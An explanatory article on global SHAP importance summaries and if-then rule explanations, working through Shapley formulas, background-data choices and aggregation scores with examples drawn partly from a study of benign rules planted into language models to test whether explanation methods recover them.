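# Global SHAP summaries and explicit rules: finding the features that drive a model's behaviour

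## Importance scores and rules as explanations of a model

A global SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) summary ranks the inputs of a machine-learning model by giving each a score for how much it contributes to the model's predictions. A rule explanation describes the same model in if-then statements. Both belong to explainable AI, the field that tries to help people understand models too large or complex to read directly. Data scientists use them to check whether a model relies on something it should ignore, or to decide which inputs are worth collecting. SHAP is based on a method from game theory that Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a team's earnings among its players.

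Both kinds of explanation treat the model as a function that takes an input $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$ and returns a number $f(x)$. Each of the $d$ entries is a feature. The mortality model in *Explainable AI for Trees* (Lundberg, Erion and colleagues, 2019) takes 79 facts about a person, such as age and blood pressure, and returns a risk of death. With some work, a language model can be treated as this kind of function too. In *Can Global XAI Methods Reveal Injected Behaviours in LLMs?*, Sovrano (2025) had language models rate topics on 11 scales, from 0.2 to 1.0 in steps of 0.2. The scales include commonality (how familiar the topic is) and positivity (how favourably people discuss it online). The same language model then wrote an explanation of each topic, and Sovrano measured properties of the text such as its length. The analysis uses only these numbers, with the 11 ratings as the input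 and one text property as the output.

Sovrano also planted rules in these models. One rule added an instruction to write several paragraphs when a topic's commonality was at most 0.4 and its positivity was at least 0.6. A simplified version of this rule is a good test case. Its output is 1 (a long explanation) when both conditions hold and 0 (a short one) otherwise. To keep the arithmetic easy, suppose that each condition holds for half of the topics and that the two are independent, although real topics don't fit these assumptions so neatly.

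### Dividing up one prediction

The *Methods Overview* chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on interpretable machine learning distinguishes local methods, which explain individual predictions, from global methods, which describe how features affect predictions on average across a dataset. A patient who asks about their own risk score needs a local explanation, while a hospital deciding whether to adopt the model needs a global one. SHAP first produces local explanations, each for a single prediction.

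It begins from the gap between the model's average output and its output for one particular $x$, and it divides that gap among the features. This requires some meaning for "the output when the model has only some of the features", since most models cannot run with blanks in the input. The usual answer is to fill the blanks from background data, a set of reference rows whose choice affects the result, and to average:

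$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right].$$

Here $S$ is the set of features that keep their values from $x$, and $X_{\bar S}$ stands for background values of all the others. With $S$ empty, $v$ is the average output. With every feature in $S$, it is $f(x)$. The SHAP value of feature $i$ is then

$$\phi_i(x) = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\left[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\right],$$

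where $N$ is the set of all $d$ features. The bracket is the change in expected output when feature $i$ joins the features already in $S$. The fraction in front looks forbidding, but it is just the share of all possible orderings in which exactly the features of $S$ come before $i$. So the recipe in words is: reveal the features one at a time, note how far the expected output jumps when feature $i$ arrives, and average that jump over every order of arrival.

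Now take a topic that meets both conditions. Before anything is known about it, the expected output is 0.25, because both conditions hold for a quarter of topics. If commonality arrives first, the expected output rises to 0.5, a jump of 0.25, and positivity then supplies the remaining 0.5. In the other order commonality arrives second and gets the 0.5. Its SHAP value is therefore

$$\phi_{\text{commonality}} = \tfrac{1}{2}(0.5 - 0.25) + \tfrac{1}{2}(1 - 0.5) = 0.375,$$

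and positivity receives 0.375 by the same sum. Add the starting average and the total is $0.25 + 0.375 + 0.375 = 1$, the actual output. The other nine features never change anything and receive 0.

In *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, Lundberg and Lee (2017) give the name local accuracy to the general property that the pieces add up to the output. They also define missingness and consistency. Missingness means that a feature absent from the input gets no credit. Consistency means that if a model changes so that a feature contributes at least as much as before, whichever other features are present, its credit must not fall. They showed that, among methods that explain a prediction as a sum of feature credits, only Shapley values satisfy all three properties. The theorem takes $v$ as given, so it cannot determine how to fill in values for the features left out.

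Older methods violate consistency, the requirement that a feature's credit not fall when the model relies on it more. *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles* (Lundberg, Erion and Lee, 2018) shows this with the same two-condition model at a different scale. A patient with fever and cough has a risk of 80, other patients have 0, and the average is 20. SHAP splits the 60-point rise equally, giving 30 to each symptom. The Saabas method, an earlier technique for decision trees, assigns credit only in the order in which the tree checks the features. This tree checks fever first, which raises the expected risk from 20 to 40, and then cough, which raises it from 40 to 80. Fever therefore gets 20 and cough gets 40, although the rule treats them identically. The paper then adds 10 points of risk for a cough, with or without fever. Cough now matters more, so the tree checks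 it first, and its Saabas credit drops from 40 to 25, while its SHAP value rises from 30 to 35.

They also asked 34 people recruited online to divide the 60 points themselves, and the most common answer was an equal split. This is mild support at best, since nearly any sensible method should split a symmetric rule equally.

### From many predictions to a bar chart

A global summary needs SHAP values for more than one input. The two-condition model has only four kinds of topic, each making up a quarter of the data, so the whole calculation fits in a table.

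| Commonality at most 0.4 | Positivity at least 0.6 | Output | SHAP value of commonality | SHAP value of positivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| yes | no | 0 | 0.125 | −0.375 |
| no | yes | 0 | −0.375 | 0.125 |
| no | no | 0 | −0.125 | −0.125 |

In every row, the two SHAP values sum to the output minus 0.25. In the second row, commonality has a positive value even though the prediction is 0, because low commonality raises the expected output when it is added before positivity. Positivity has a larger negative value, which brings the output down to 0.

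Averaging either column as it stands gives exactly 0, since the positive and negative values cancel. The usual summary drops the signs first:

$$I_i = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} \left|\phi_i(x^{(k)})\right|,$$

where $m$ is the number of inputs. For commonality this is $(0.375 + 0.125 + 0.375 + 0.125)/4 = 0.25$, and positivity scores the same. The bar chart has two bars of length 0.25 and nine of length 0. The documentation page for SHAP's *bar plot*, part of the standard software library, defines global importance in this way, as the mean absolute value over all the samples supplied, though other ways of combining the values exist. It pays to check what went into a chart of this type: if the user supplies a single row, SHAP draws a local chart for that row with the same function.

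The global score omits some information about a feature's effects. *φ-Table* (2025), which proposes adding a statistical table to SHAP rankings, notes that a large score does not give the feature one overall direction of effect. In the example, commonality raises the output for half of the topics and lowers it for the rest, but its bar of 0.25 does not show either direction. The score also combines an effect's strength with its frequency. If each condition held for one topic in ten, each feature would receive 0.495 at a topic that met both, but its global score would be 0.018. Lundberg and colleagues found this pattern in their mortality model, where some medical tests had low global importance but dominated the predictions for a few people.

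In *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026) studied reward models, which score chatbot responses as a stand-in for human judgement during training. They described each response by 84 features plus metadata, then trained a small neural network to predict, from the differences between a preferred and a rejected response, how likely the reward model was to pick the preferred one. SHAP values for the network formed a matrix with a row for each pair of responses and a column for each feature, which they condensed into mean absolute values for blocks of related features. On PRISM, one of their two datasets, the strongest determinant was which chatbot had written the responses. However, SHAP explained the small network, which accounted for between 39% and 56% of the variance in the reward model's behaviour on PRISM, depending on the measure. The ranking therefore describes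 the reward model only as well as the network imitates it.

### The same model as a rule

Written as a rule, the example model is one line:

IF commonality ≤ 0.4 AND positivity ≥ 0.6 THEN the explanation is long, ELSE it is short.

The part between IF and THEN is the predicate. It uses two of the eleven features and gives, for each, a threshold and the side of the threshold that counts. The AND means that both conditions must hold. The rule applies to inputs for which the predicate is true, and the ELSE part, or default, covers all the others. The firing rate is the fraction of inputs in the data for which the predicate is true, which here is 25%. Rule learners usually report this number, often called support, together with an accuracy. In *Decision Rules*, another chapter of Molnar's textbook, a rule that big houses in good locations have high value applies to 100 houses out of 1,000 and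 is correct for 85 of them, so its support is 10% and its accuracy 85%.

Friedman and Popescu (2008), in *Predictive learning via rule ensembles*, give the formal version. A rule is a product of yes-or-no tests,

$$r(x) = \prod_{j} I(x_j \in s_j),$$

where $I$ is 1 if its condition is true and 0 if not, and $s_j$ is the set of values that the rule allows for feature $j$. One failed test makes the whole product 0, which is how multiplication does the job of AND. For ordered features $s_j$ is an interval, and for categories it is a list. One of their examples fires for people aged 18 to 33 who rent their home and are either single or living with a partner unmarried, and it raises the predicted odds that they go to bars and night clubs. The THEN part of such a rule is an amount to add to a prediction, so many rules can contribute to the same output.

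A reader can work out the example model's output for any new topic from the rule, but not from the bar chart. The chart shows which two features matter and that they matter equally, but it leaves out the thresholds and the AND, and other rules produce exactly the same chart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) puts attributions and rules in separate categories for a related reason. It treats attribution as the narrow task of dividing a single prediction among features, and explanation as a wider class that includes rules.

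A short rule exists here because the model is itself a short rule. Rules are less suited to linear relationships, which SHAP values handle without difficulty. They can only approximate a slope with a series of steps, and each step needs another rule. Molnar complains about this problem in the rules that an algorithm learned for daily bicycle rentals, where the count rises roughly in a straight line with the count from two days earlier.

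### What it means for a feature to drive a model

Lundberg and colleagues (2018) describe feature importance as insight into "what features drive the model's prediction", a phrase people use for at least three different claims.

Saying that a feature drives a model can mean three things. The first is that the function depends on the feature. *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values* (Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg, 2025) defines this precisely. A function depends on feature $i$ over a set of inputs if the set contains two inputs that differ only in feature $i$ and give different outputs. One such pair is enough, however rare. The second is that the feature moves outputs on the data at hand. This is a matter of degree and changes when the data change, and the SHAP bar chart is meant to measure it. The third is that the feature appears in the rule that someone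 wrote, whether as a line of code, a company policy or an instruction to a chatbot.

For positivity in the worked example all three are true. Small changes pull them apart.

| Situation | Function depends on the feature | Feature moves outputs on the data | Feature is in the written rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positivity, in the worked example | yes | yes | yes |
| Positivity, when every topic in the data scores at least 0.6 | yes, over all possible topics | no | yes |
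| Controversy, after someone adds "AND controversy ≤ 1.0" | no | no | yes |
| Technical complication, if the model also writes more about technical topics out of habit | yes | yes | no |

In the second situation, the positivity condition is always true, so only commonality makes a difference. With background rows from the same data, commonality's bar grows to 0.5 and positivity's shrinks to 0, although the code has not changed. In the third situation, no rating exceeds 1.0, so the new test never fails. Friedman and Popescu's definition covers this case, because they count a feature as defining a rule only if the rule excludes some of its values.

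A feature that the function ignores everywhere gets a SHAP value of exactly 0 under the formula above, because filling it in never changes $v$. But a SHAP value of 0 does not prove that the function ignores the feature. Bhattacharjee and colleagues constructed a function that depends on a feature within the data themselves, yet gives it a SHAP value of 0 at every data point.

A model's behaviour can also differ in practice from the rule it was given. Sovrano's simplest planted rule was to answer in one sentence for topics with commonality up to 0.8 and to write several paragraphs for the rest. Sovrano then measured the distance correlation between commonality and answer length, which ranges from 0 to 1 and also picks up curved relationships. Under the same written rule, it was 0.87 for GPT-4o mini and 0.15 for Llama-3.1 8B. Part of that difference may come from the ratings, since each model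 scored its own collection of topics, and the rule produces little variation in length if a model rates few topics at 1.0. Even so, an explanation method that ranked commonality low for the Llama model might describe the outputs correctly but fail to recover the rule.

"Drive" also suggests causation. A causal effect is what would happen if someone intervened on the feature in the world, and Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods do not measure this without further assumptions about how the data arose. If blood pressure has a long bar in a mortality model, the model's output responds to the number in that column. A clinical trial would be needed to find out whether lowering a patient's blood pressure would lengthen their life.

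## Setting up the SHAP calculation

Before calculating SHAP values, an analyst has to decide how to fill in the absent features, which rows to fill them from and which of the model's outputs to explain. Most models have too many features for a brute-force calculation, so the analyst also has to choose an algorithm. Different choices can produce different feature rankings for the same model.

### Interventional and observational SHAP

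The worked example filled each blank with background values, whatever the known features were. This is interventional SHAP: it sets the known inputs by hand, as an experimenter would, and leaves the distribution of the others alone. Observational SHAP uses only background values that occur together with the known ones, which changes $v(S)$ to

$$v_{\text{obs}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right].$$

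To fill in a missing body weight for someone two metres tall, interventional SHAP draws from anyone in the background data, while observational SHAP draws from people of about that height. Some papers call these marginal and conditional SHAP. They give the same values when features are independent.

Interventional and observational SHAP can credit different columns when features are correlated. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) uses a model that returns its first feature and ignores its second. The two features are always equal and take the values 0 and 1 equally often. When both are 1, the output is 0.5 above its average. Interventional SHAP assigns the whole 0.5 to the first feature. Observational SHAP assigns 0.25 to each, because knowing either feature reveals the other, so the expected output rises to 1 whichever is added first.

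If the model uses both features, correlation moves credit between them in the observational values. Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) give an example in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*. They explain the linear model $f(x) = x_1 + 2x_2 + 3x_3$ at the point $(1,1,1)$, where every feature has mean 0 and variance 1. The interventional values are 1, 2 and 3 whatever the correlations, because in a linear model a feature's value is its coefficient times its distance from the mean. If the second and third features have correlation $\rho$ and follow a joint normal distribution, their observational values are $2 + \rho/2$ and $3 - \rho/2$. Both approach 2.5 as $\rho$ approaches 1.

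Lundberg and Lee defined SHAP observationally and used the interventional version as an approximation. Janzing and colleagues argue that the interventional version is the right quantity, since the aim is to learn how the model's output responds to its inputs. The usual objection is that interventional SHAP runs the model on impossible inputs, such as a two-metre adult with the weight of a toddler, where nothing in training constrains the output. Bhattacharjee and colleagues note that it is still more common in practice, because observational SHAP requires sampling from a conditional distribution, which is difficult.

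Chen and colleagues think the choice between interventional and observational SHAP values depends on the purpose, and they test this on two tasks. In the first, they ranked the features of loan applicants by SHAP value and reset them to the average one at a time. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster under the interventional ranking. This was close to guaranteed, because in their logistic model the interventional value is exactly the change in log-odds from such a reset. The second task is more informative. They simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes and fitted a lasso, a linear model that tends to keep one feature from a correlated group and drop the rest. Observational SHAP recovered more of the true genes because it also credited those the lasso had dropped. Interventional values are therefore the better choice for finding out what drives a model, though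 observational values may be preferable when the model is used to study the world.

### Average background data or a single reference row

Suppose that a model adds $a$ to its output whenever a condition on one feature holds, and that the condition holds for a fraction $p$ of the data. If the background is a representative sample, the average output already contains $ap$ from this trigger. Revealing the feature raises the expected output by $a(1-p)$ when the trigger fires and lowers it by $ap$ when it does not. The mean absolute SHAP value is

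$$p \cdot a(1-p) + (1-p) \cdot ap = 2ap(1-p).$$

If a single reference row on which the trigger does not fire replaces the background sample, the SHAP value becomes $a$ when the trigger fires and 0 otherwise, with a mean of $ap$. For a trigger that fires on 90% of the data, the score is $0.18a$ with the sample and $0.9a$ with the reference row. This difference can change a feature ranking. A second feature that adds $a/2$ to half of the rows scores $0.25a$ with either background, so it ranks above the trigger with the sample and far below it with the reference row.

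*The Explanation Game* (2019) explains that a SHAP value under a background distribution is the average of the values computed against each background row separately. At $p = 0.9$, nine in ten background rows fire the trigger. For an input that also fires it, the trigger's value is 0 against those rows and $a$ against the remaining tenth, so the average is $0.1a$. The score from average data therefore measures how much the trigger makes outputs vary. It is the same for a trigger that fires on 10% of inputs as for one that fires on 90%, and it falls to 0 for a trigger that always fires.

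Conjunctions bring another surprise. Let the model add $a$ only when two independent conditions both hold. Write $A$ and $B$ for the conditions, each 1 when true and 0 when false, with firing rates $p$ and $q$. Their product splits into four terms:

$$AB = pq + q(A-p) + p(B-q) + (A-p)(B-q).$$

The first term is the average, the next two are the effects of each condition alone, and the last is their interaction. When features are independent, SHAP gives each feature its own term plus an equal share of every interaction it takes part in, a result that Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026) set out in *Generalized Functional ANOVA*. The feature behind $A$ therefore receives

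$$\phi_A = a(A-p)\left[q + \tfrac{1}{2}(B-q)\right].$$

The bracket is always positive and averages $q$, so the mean absolute SHAP value is $2apq(1-p)$. For the feature behind $B$ it is $2apq(1-q)$. With firing rates of $p = 0.2$ and $q = 0.5$, the scores are $0.16a$ and $0.10a$. The rarer condition ranks higher, although both conditions are equally necessary for the rule to fire.

A reference row that meets neither condition removes the difference. Nothing happens until both features have arrived, so they split $a$ equally on the 10% of inputs that meet both conditions, and each scores $0.05a$. Other reference rows give other answers:

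| Background | Score of the rarer condition (0.2) | Score of the commoner condition (0.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Average data | $0.16a$ | $0.10a$ |
| One row that meets neither condition | $0.05a$ | $0.05a$ |
| One row that meets only the commoner condition | $0.15a$ | $0.05a$ |
| One row that meets only the rarer condition | $0.20a$ | $0.30a$ |
| One row that meets both | $0.60a$ | $0.30a$ |

The order reverses in the fourth line. Such rows are easy to pick by accident. For example, a row of near-minimum ratings, like the one in Sovrano's language-model study, meets "commonality at most 0.4" but fails "positivity at least 0.6".

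*Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (2021) recommends choosing the background to match the comparison the user wants to make. For example, to learn why some applicants fare worse than successful ones, an analyst could use the successful applicants as the background. A single background row makes sense when it represents a real "off" state. Tabular data seldom have such a state, as *Rethinking XAI Evaluation* (2026) points out, and rows of zeros, means or medians can each produce different results. According to *RelShap* (2026), drawing the background sample from the training rows rather than from all the rows has a negligible effect as long as the two have similar distributions.

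### Which output to explain

A classifier can output log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of "yes" to the probability of "no"), the probability of "yes" or a final decision. In *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?*, Kumar and Chandran (2021) simulated a million inputs to a logistic model with two independent features and calculated how many times more important the stronger feature was for each type of output.

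| Effects of the two features on the log-odds (standard deviations) | Log-odds | Probability | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 and 1 | 2.00 | 2.19 | 2.28 |
| 5 and 1 | 5.00 | 6.41 | 6.26 |

On the log-odds scale the effects add up, so the ratio of the scores equals the ratio of the spreads. Probabilities flatten out near 0 and 1, so once the stronger feature has pushed the output into a flat region, the weaker one can change it only slightly. When the spreads were tiny (0.02 and 0.01), the inputs stayed on a nearly straight part of the curve and the probability ratio returned to 2.00.

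The stronger feature ranked higher in all of these simulations. Results for single predictions were less stable. In the first row's setting, the sign of a SHAP value differed between the log-odds and the decision for about 22% of inputs, and the more important feature differed for about 7%.

A global ranking can also flip between output scales if the features have different firing rates. Suppose that one condition holds for half of the inputs and adds 2 to the log-odds, while an independent one holds for a tenth of them and adds 3. With average background data, the formula $2ap(1-p)$ gives scores of 1.0 and 0.54, so the common condition ranks first. If the model answers "yes" when the total addition is at least 2.5, only the rare condition can reach that threshold on its own. On the decision scale, the rare condition therefore scores 0.18 and the common one scores 0. Kumar and Chandran advise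 explaining the output that people will use, which is the decision if the model accepts or rejects loans and the probability if a bank needs expected default rates.

### What the algorithms approximate

An exact calculation needs $v(S)$ for every subset of the features. The 11 ratings in Sovrano's study have 2,048 subsets, which is manageable, but the 79 features of the mortality model have about $6 \times 10^{23}$.

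Permutation sampling draws random orders of arrival and averages the jumps in expected output over those orders alone. The estimate is right on average, and halving its typical error takes four times as many orders. KernelSHAP treats the problem as a regression. It switches subsets of features on and off, records the expected output for each, and fits a sum of one number per feature to the results. For a subset $S$ the regression uses the weight

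$$\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)}.$$

With 11 features, a subset of one feature gets 126 times the weight of a subset of five. The formula gives infinite weight to the empty and full sets, so KernelSHAP instead requires the sum to match the model's output exactly for those two sets. The regression's coefficients are the exact SHAP values if it covers every subset, but in practice it usually covers only a sample.

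TreeSHAP works only on decision trees and ensembles of them. It uses the trees' branching structure to avoid listing every subset of features, and gives exact values in time proportional to the number of trees, the number of leaves and the square of the depth. The interventional version needs background rows, while the path-dependent version estimates conditional averages from the training data that went down each branch. Sarpong and Commey warn that the two versions differ whenever features are correlated, so "exact TreeSHAP values" is an incomplete description.

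Sampling the background also adds noise. In *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP*, Hwang, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times per prediction, each time with a different random set of 100 background rows. For a neural network trained on a large credit dataset, the most important feature differed between two runs in 43% of comparisons. The data had ten features, and the budget of 1,024 subsets covers every combination of them, so the background rows are the likely cause. A common remedy is to summarise the background with a few k-means cluster centres. This made the results consistent across runs, but on the same dataset the top three features often differed from those found using the full training data as the background, because the cluster centres are a different background.

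Those figures concern single predictions. Averaging across predictions to get a global score removes only part of the noise, because every explained row shares the same background sample. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*, explained a neural network's predictions for 13,476 intensive-care admissions, using 100 random backgrounds of each size. They split each ranking into quarters and compared the quarters across runs. Agreement on exact order, where 1 means identical, rose from 0.43 with 100 background rows to 0.64 with 1,000. Agreement on which features fell into each quarter was much higher, at 0.87 and 0.92. The top and bottom of the ranking were steadier than the middle. The study covered only one dataset and one network, but it suggests treating 100 rows, the number that the SHAP documentation recommends, as a minimum when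 the order of closely ranked features matters.

The number of rows to explain seems to matter less. In *φ-Table*'s tests, a ranking from 50 explained rows agreed closely with one from as many as 600.

### Grouping correlated features

When several columns carry the same information, a ranking splits the importance of that information among them. Suppose a linear model puts a weight of 0.5 on each of two copies of a measurement and 0.7 on an unrelated feature with the same spread. Interventional SHAP ranks the unrelated feature first, although the measurement has a total weight of 1.0.

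Grouping treats the related columns as one feature, so they enter the calculation together and get a single SHAP value. It also avoids some of the impossible inputs. For example, if height and weight form a group, the calculation never combines one person's height with another's weight. However, the single value doesn't show which column in the group the model uses.

Adding up the finished bars of separate features can't replace scoring them as a group. If a model subtracts one copy of a measurement from the other, its output on real data is always 0 and so is the group's score, but interventional SHAP gives each copy a bar of the same positive length. Interactions can also make the sum differ from the group's score. If a rule needs three conditions and the reference row meets none of them, each condition gets a third of the credit on an input that meets all three. If two of the conditions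 are grouped, the group gets half the credit, although their separate scores add up to two thirds. Scores from different groupings are therefore not comparable.

### Settings to state with a ranking

Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting attributions and fill it in for an imaginary credit model. The entry names the output (probability of default), the features (14 columns), the background (1,000 training rows) and the method (interventional TreeSHAP, exact). It also warns that income and debt-to-income ratio have a correlation of 0.71. Their checklist is for single predictions, and a global ranking needs a few more details. A usable statement would cover:

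- the model, and the output explained, with its scale;
- what counts as a feature, including any groups;
- interventional or observational treatment of absent features, and which features are strongly correlated;
- the background rows, with their source and number, or the full contents of a single reference row;
- the rows explained, and how the analyst combined their SHAP values;
- the algorithm and its version, with the number of subsets or orders if it samples;
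- the random seeds, and how far the ranking moved over repeated runs.

Few published bar charts come with the last item. Hwang and colleagues argue that it should be routine, because a single run can't show whether the top feature would rank first again in another run.

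## Combining local SHAP values into one score per feature

A global ranking reduces each feature's column of SHAP values, with one value per explained row, to a single number. The bar charts so far used the mean absolute value. *Statistical Inference and Learning for Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP)* (Whitehouse, Sawarni and Syrgkanis, 2026) describes this and the mean squared value as the two most common choices. There are other summaries, and the choice can change which feature ranks first because each summary reflects a different aspect of the column's distribution.

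### Seven summaries of the same column

Write $\phi_i^{(k)}$ for the SHAP value of feature $i$ in row $k$, with $m$ rows in total. Four of the summaries ignore signs and use only the sizes of the values. One is the mean absolute value, $I_i$, and the others are:

$$R_i = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_k \left(\phi_i^{(k)}\right)^2}, \qquad M_i = \max_k \left|\phi_i^{(k)}\right|, \qquad U_i = I_i + s_i.$$

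$R_i$ is the root mean square and $M_i$ is the maximum. $U_i$ is the upper-bound score, where $s_i$ is the standard deviation of the absolute values. Sovrano ranks features by $U_i$ and then divides each score by the total over all features, which leaves the order unchanged.

Okeson, Caruana and colleagues (2021), in *Summarize with Caution*, propose three more scores. The range is the largest signed SHAP value minus the smallest. The typical range is the 95th percentile minus the 5th, so a few extreme rows can't affect it. The frequency in the top three is the fraction of rows in which the feature has one of the three largest absolute SHAP values. They acknowledge that the percentiles and the cutoff of three are arbitrary.

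To see how one extreme row affects each summary, suppose a feature has a SHAP value of 0.1 in 500 rows and −0.1 in another 500, and one of the positive values then changes to 10.

| Summary | Question it answers | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | How far does the feature move a prediction on average? | 0.10 | 0.11 |
| Root mean square | How far does it move predictions, if large movements count for more? | 0.10 | 0.33 |
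| Upper-bound score | How far does it move predictions, with a bonus for uneven effects? | 0.10 | 0.42 |
| Maximum | What is the furthest it moves any prediction? | 0.10 | 10.00 |
| Range | How far apart are its highest and lowest contributions? | 0.20 | 10.10 |
| 5th-to-95th-percentile range | How far apart are they without the most extreme tenth of rows? | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Frequency in the top three | In what share of rows is it among the strongest features? | depends on the other features | changes by at most 0.001 |

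The root mean square gives large SHAP values more weight than the mean does because it squares the values before averaging them. A SHAP value 100 times as large as each of the others adds 10,000 times as much to the sum of squares.

Dibaeinia and Sinha (2023), in *CIMLA*, give a reason for using the root mean square anyway. They were comparing gene regulation in people with and without Alzheimer's disease and needed one score for each regulating gene. In a linear model whose features are independent and all have a variance of 1, the root mean square of a feature's SHAP values equals the size of its coefficient, which people already use to rank features. The mean absolute value also depends on the shape of the feature's distribution. For a yes-or-no feature rescaled to a variance of 1, it equals the coefficient's size if the answer is "yes" half of the time, but only a fifth of that if the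 answer is "yes" 1% of the time. This is a good argument for anyone who already accepts coefficients as the measure of importance, but it won't persuade someone who thinks a rare feature should score lower.

Features can also be scored by their ranks within each row. In their study of reward models, Verhoeven and colleagues reported a harmonic mean rank alongside the mean absolute SHAP value. They ranked the blocks of features within each row, averaged 1 divided by the rank over all rows, and inverted the result, so the best possible score is 1. Like the frequency in the top three, this score measures importance relative to the other features in the same row, so a feature with small SHAP values can score well if the others have even smaller ones.

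### A model with three triggers

For a single trigger with effect $a$ and firing rate $p$, average background data gave SHAP values of $a(1-p)$ when it fires and $-ap$ when it does not, with a mean absolute value of $2ap(1-p)$. The two absolute values lie $a|1-2p|$ apart. The standard deviation of a two-valued quantity is the gap between the values times $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, so the other ingredients of the main summaries are:

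$$\text{standard deviation} = a|1-2p|\sqrt{p(1-p)}, \qquad \text{maximum} = a\cdot\max(p,\,1-p).$$

The root mean square is $a\sqrt{p(1-p)}$, and the range is $a$. Like the mean, these scores are the same at firing rates of 1% and 99%, although at 99% the maximum comes from a row where the trigger does not fire.

Suppose a model adds up three independent triggers. Trigger A adds 1 to the output on half of the rows, B adds 2 on a tenth, and C adds 4 on one in a hundred. Because the model only adds them, each trigger has the SHAP values it would have alone. For B, these are 1.8 on a tenth of the rows and −0.2 on the rest. Their absolute values have a mean of $0.1 \times 1.8 + 0.9 \times 0.2 = 0.36$ and a standard deviation of $1.6 \times 0.3 = 0.48$. The upper-bound score is the sum of the two, 0.84.

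| Summary | A (adds 1 to 50%) | B (adds 2 to 10%) | C (adds 4 to 1%) | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute value | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.08 | A |
| Upper-bound score | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.47 | B |
| Root mean square | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.40 | B |
| Maximum | 0.50 | 1.80 | 3.96 | C |
| Range | 1.00 | 2.00 | 4.00 | C |
| 5th-to-95th-percentile range | 1.00 | 2.00 | 0.00 | B |
| Share of rows in which it has the largest SHAP value | 89.1% | 9.9% | 1.0% | A |

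The last line replaces the frequency in the top three, which would be 100% for every feature in a model with only three.

All three answers are defensible. In a typical row, A contributes more than B or C. Learning whether B fires reduces the squared error in guessing the output more than learning about A or C. C produces the largest change, which matters most to someone checking whether the model ever does anything drastic.

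The three main summaries differ in how much they fall as an effect becomes rarer. If a trigger fired on 0.1% of rows instead of 1%, its mean absolute value would be 90% lower, its upper-bound score about 70% lower, and its maximum almost unchanged. For an effect of a given size, the upper-bound score is highest when the trigger fires on about 31% or 69% of rows.

This compromise depends on the background. With a single reference row on which no trigger fires, each upper-bound score becomes $a\left[p + \sqrt{p(1-p)}\right]$. The three scores are then 1.00, 0.80 and 0.44, so A comes first. The means are 0.50, 0.20 and 0.04, so the score still favours B more than the mean does, but the added standard deviation is no longer large enough to change the order. Sovrano's language-model study uses a single row of near-minimum ratings, so this second calculation better reflects how the score behaves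 there.

One weakness of the maximum, which the table doesn't show, is that it depends on how many rows the analyst explains. A random sample of 100 rows has a 37% chance of including none where C fires, and C's maximum is then 0.04 instead of 3.96. The analyst needs about 300 rows for a 95% chance of seeing C fire at least once.

### Why the upper-bound score resembles the root mean square

In the three-trigger table, the upper-bound score and the root mean square give the same order. This follows from a short calculation. The mean of the squares equals the square of the mean plus the square of the standard deviation, so

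$$R_i^2 = I_i^2 + s_i^2, \qquad U_i^2 = (I_i + s_i)^2 = R_i^2 + 2I_i s_i.$$

The extra term $2I_i s_i$ can't be negative, and it can't exceed $I_i^2 + s_i^2$, because the difference between them is the square $(I_i - s_i)^2$. Therefore

$$R_i \le U_i \le \sqrt{2}\,R_i \approx 1.41\,R_i.$$

This holds for any model, background and set of SHAP values, as long as the standard deviation is calculated by dividing by the number of rows, not by one less. The ratio of $U_i$ to $R_i$ is 1 when all the absolute values are equal, as for trigger A. It reaches 1.41 when the standard deviation equals the mean. For a single trigger with average background data, this happens at firing rates of about 15% and 85%. The ratio for B is 1.40.

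So if one feature's root mean square is more than 1.41 times another's, the upper-bound score must also rank it higher. For closer pairs, the order can change. For example, a trigger that adds 1.5 to a tenth of the rows has a root mean square of 0.45, just below A's 0.50, but its upper-bound score is 0.63. The upper-bound score is in effect a root mean square with a modest increase for unevenness. Sovrano found that it ranked planted features higher than the mean or the maximum did, and much of that advantage may come from squaring.

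Mean squared SHAP values can also be related to the variance of the output. In the three-trigger model, they are 0.25, 0.36 and 0.16, which add up to the output's variance of 0.77, so one could say that B accounts for 47% of the variance. This works only because the triggers are independent and do not interact. In the earlier example with commonality and positivity, the output has a variance of 0.1875, but each feature has a mean squared SHAP value of 0.078, and these add up to only 0.156. The total falls short because SHAP gives each feature half of the interaction, so each mean square includes only a quarter of the interaction's variance.

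*The many Shapley values for explainable artificial intelligence* (Borgonovo, Plischke and Rabitti, 2024) describes Shapley effects, which avoid the shortfall by dividing up the variance itself. The value of a set of features is the variance that the set explains. Each feature in the example then receives 0.094, and these add up to the full variance. A report of the share of the variance due to a feature should therefore use Shapley effects rather than squared SHAP values.

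### What the name "upper bound" gets wrong

Sovrano says that adding the standard deviation captures "the upper bound of each feature's importance", but the resulting score is neither the top of a confidence interval nor a limit that no contribution exceeds.

A confidence interval for the mean describes how far the estimate might be from the true average. Its width depends on the standard deviation divided by $\sqrt{m}$, so it narrows as the number of rows $m$ grows. For trigger B and 10,000 random rows, this quantity is 0.0048, which gives a 95% interval of about 0.35 to 0.37. The upper-bound score of 0.84 is far outside that interval, and explaining a million rows would not bring it closer, because it measures how much the feature's contributions differ from row to row.

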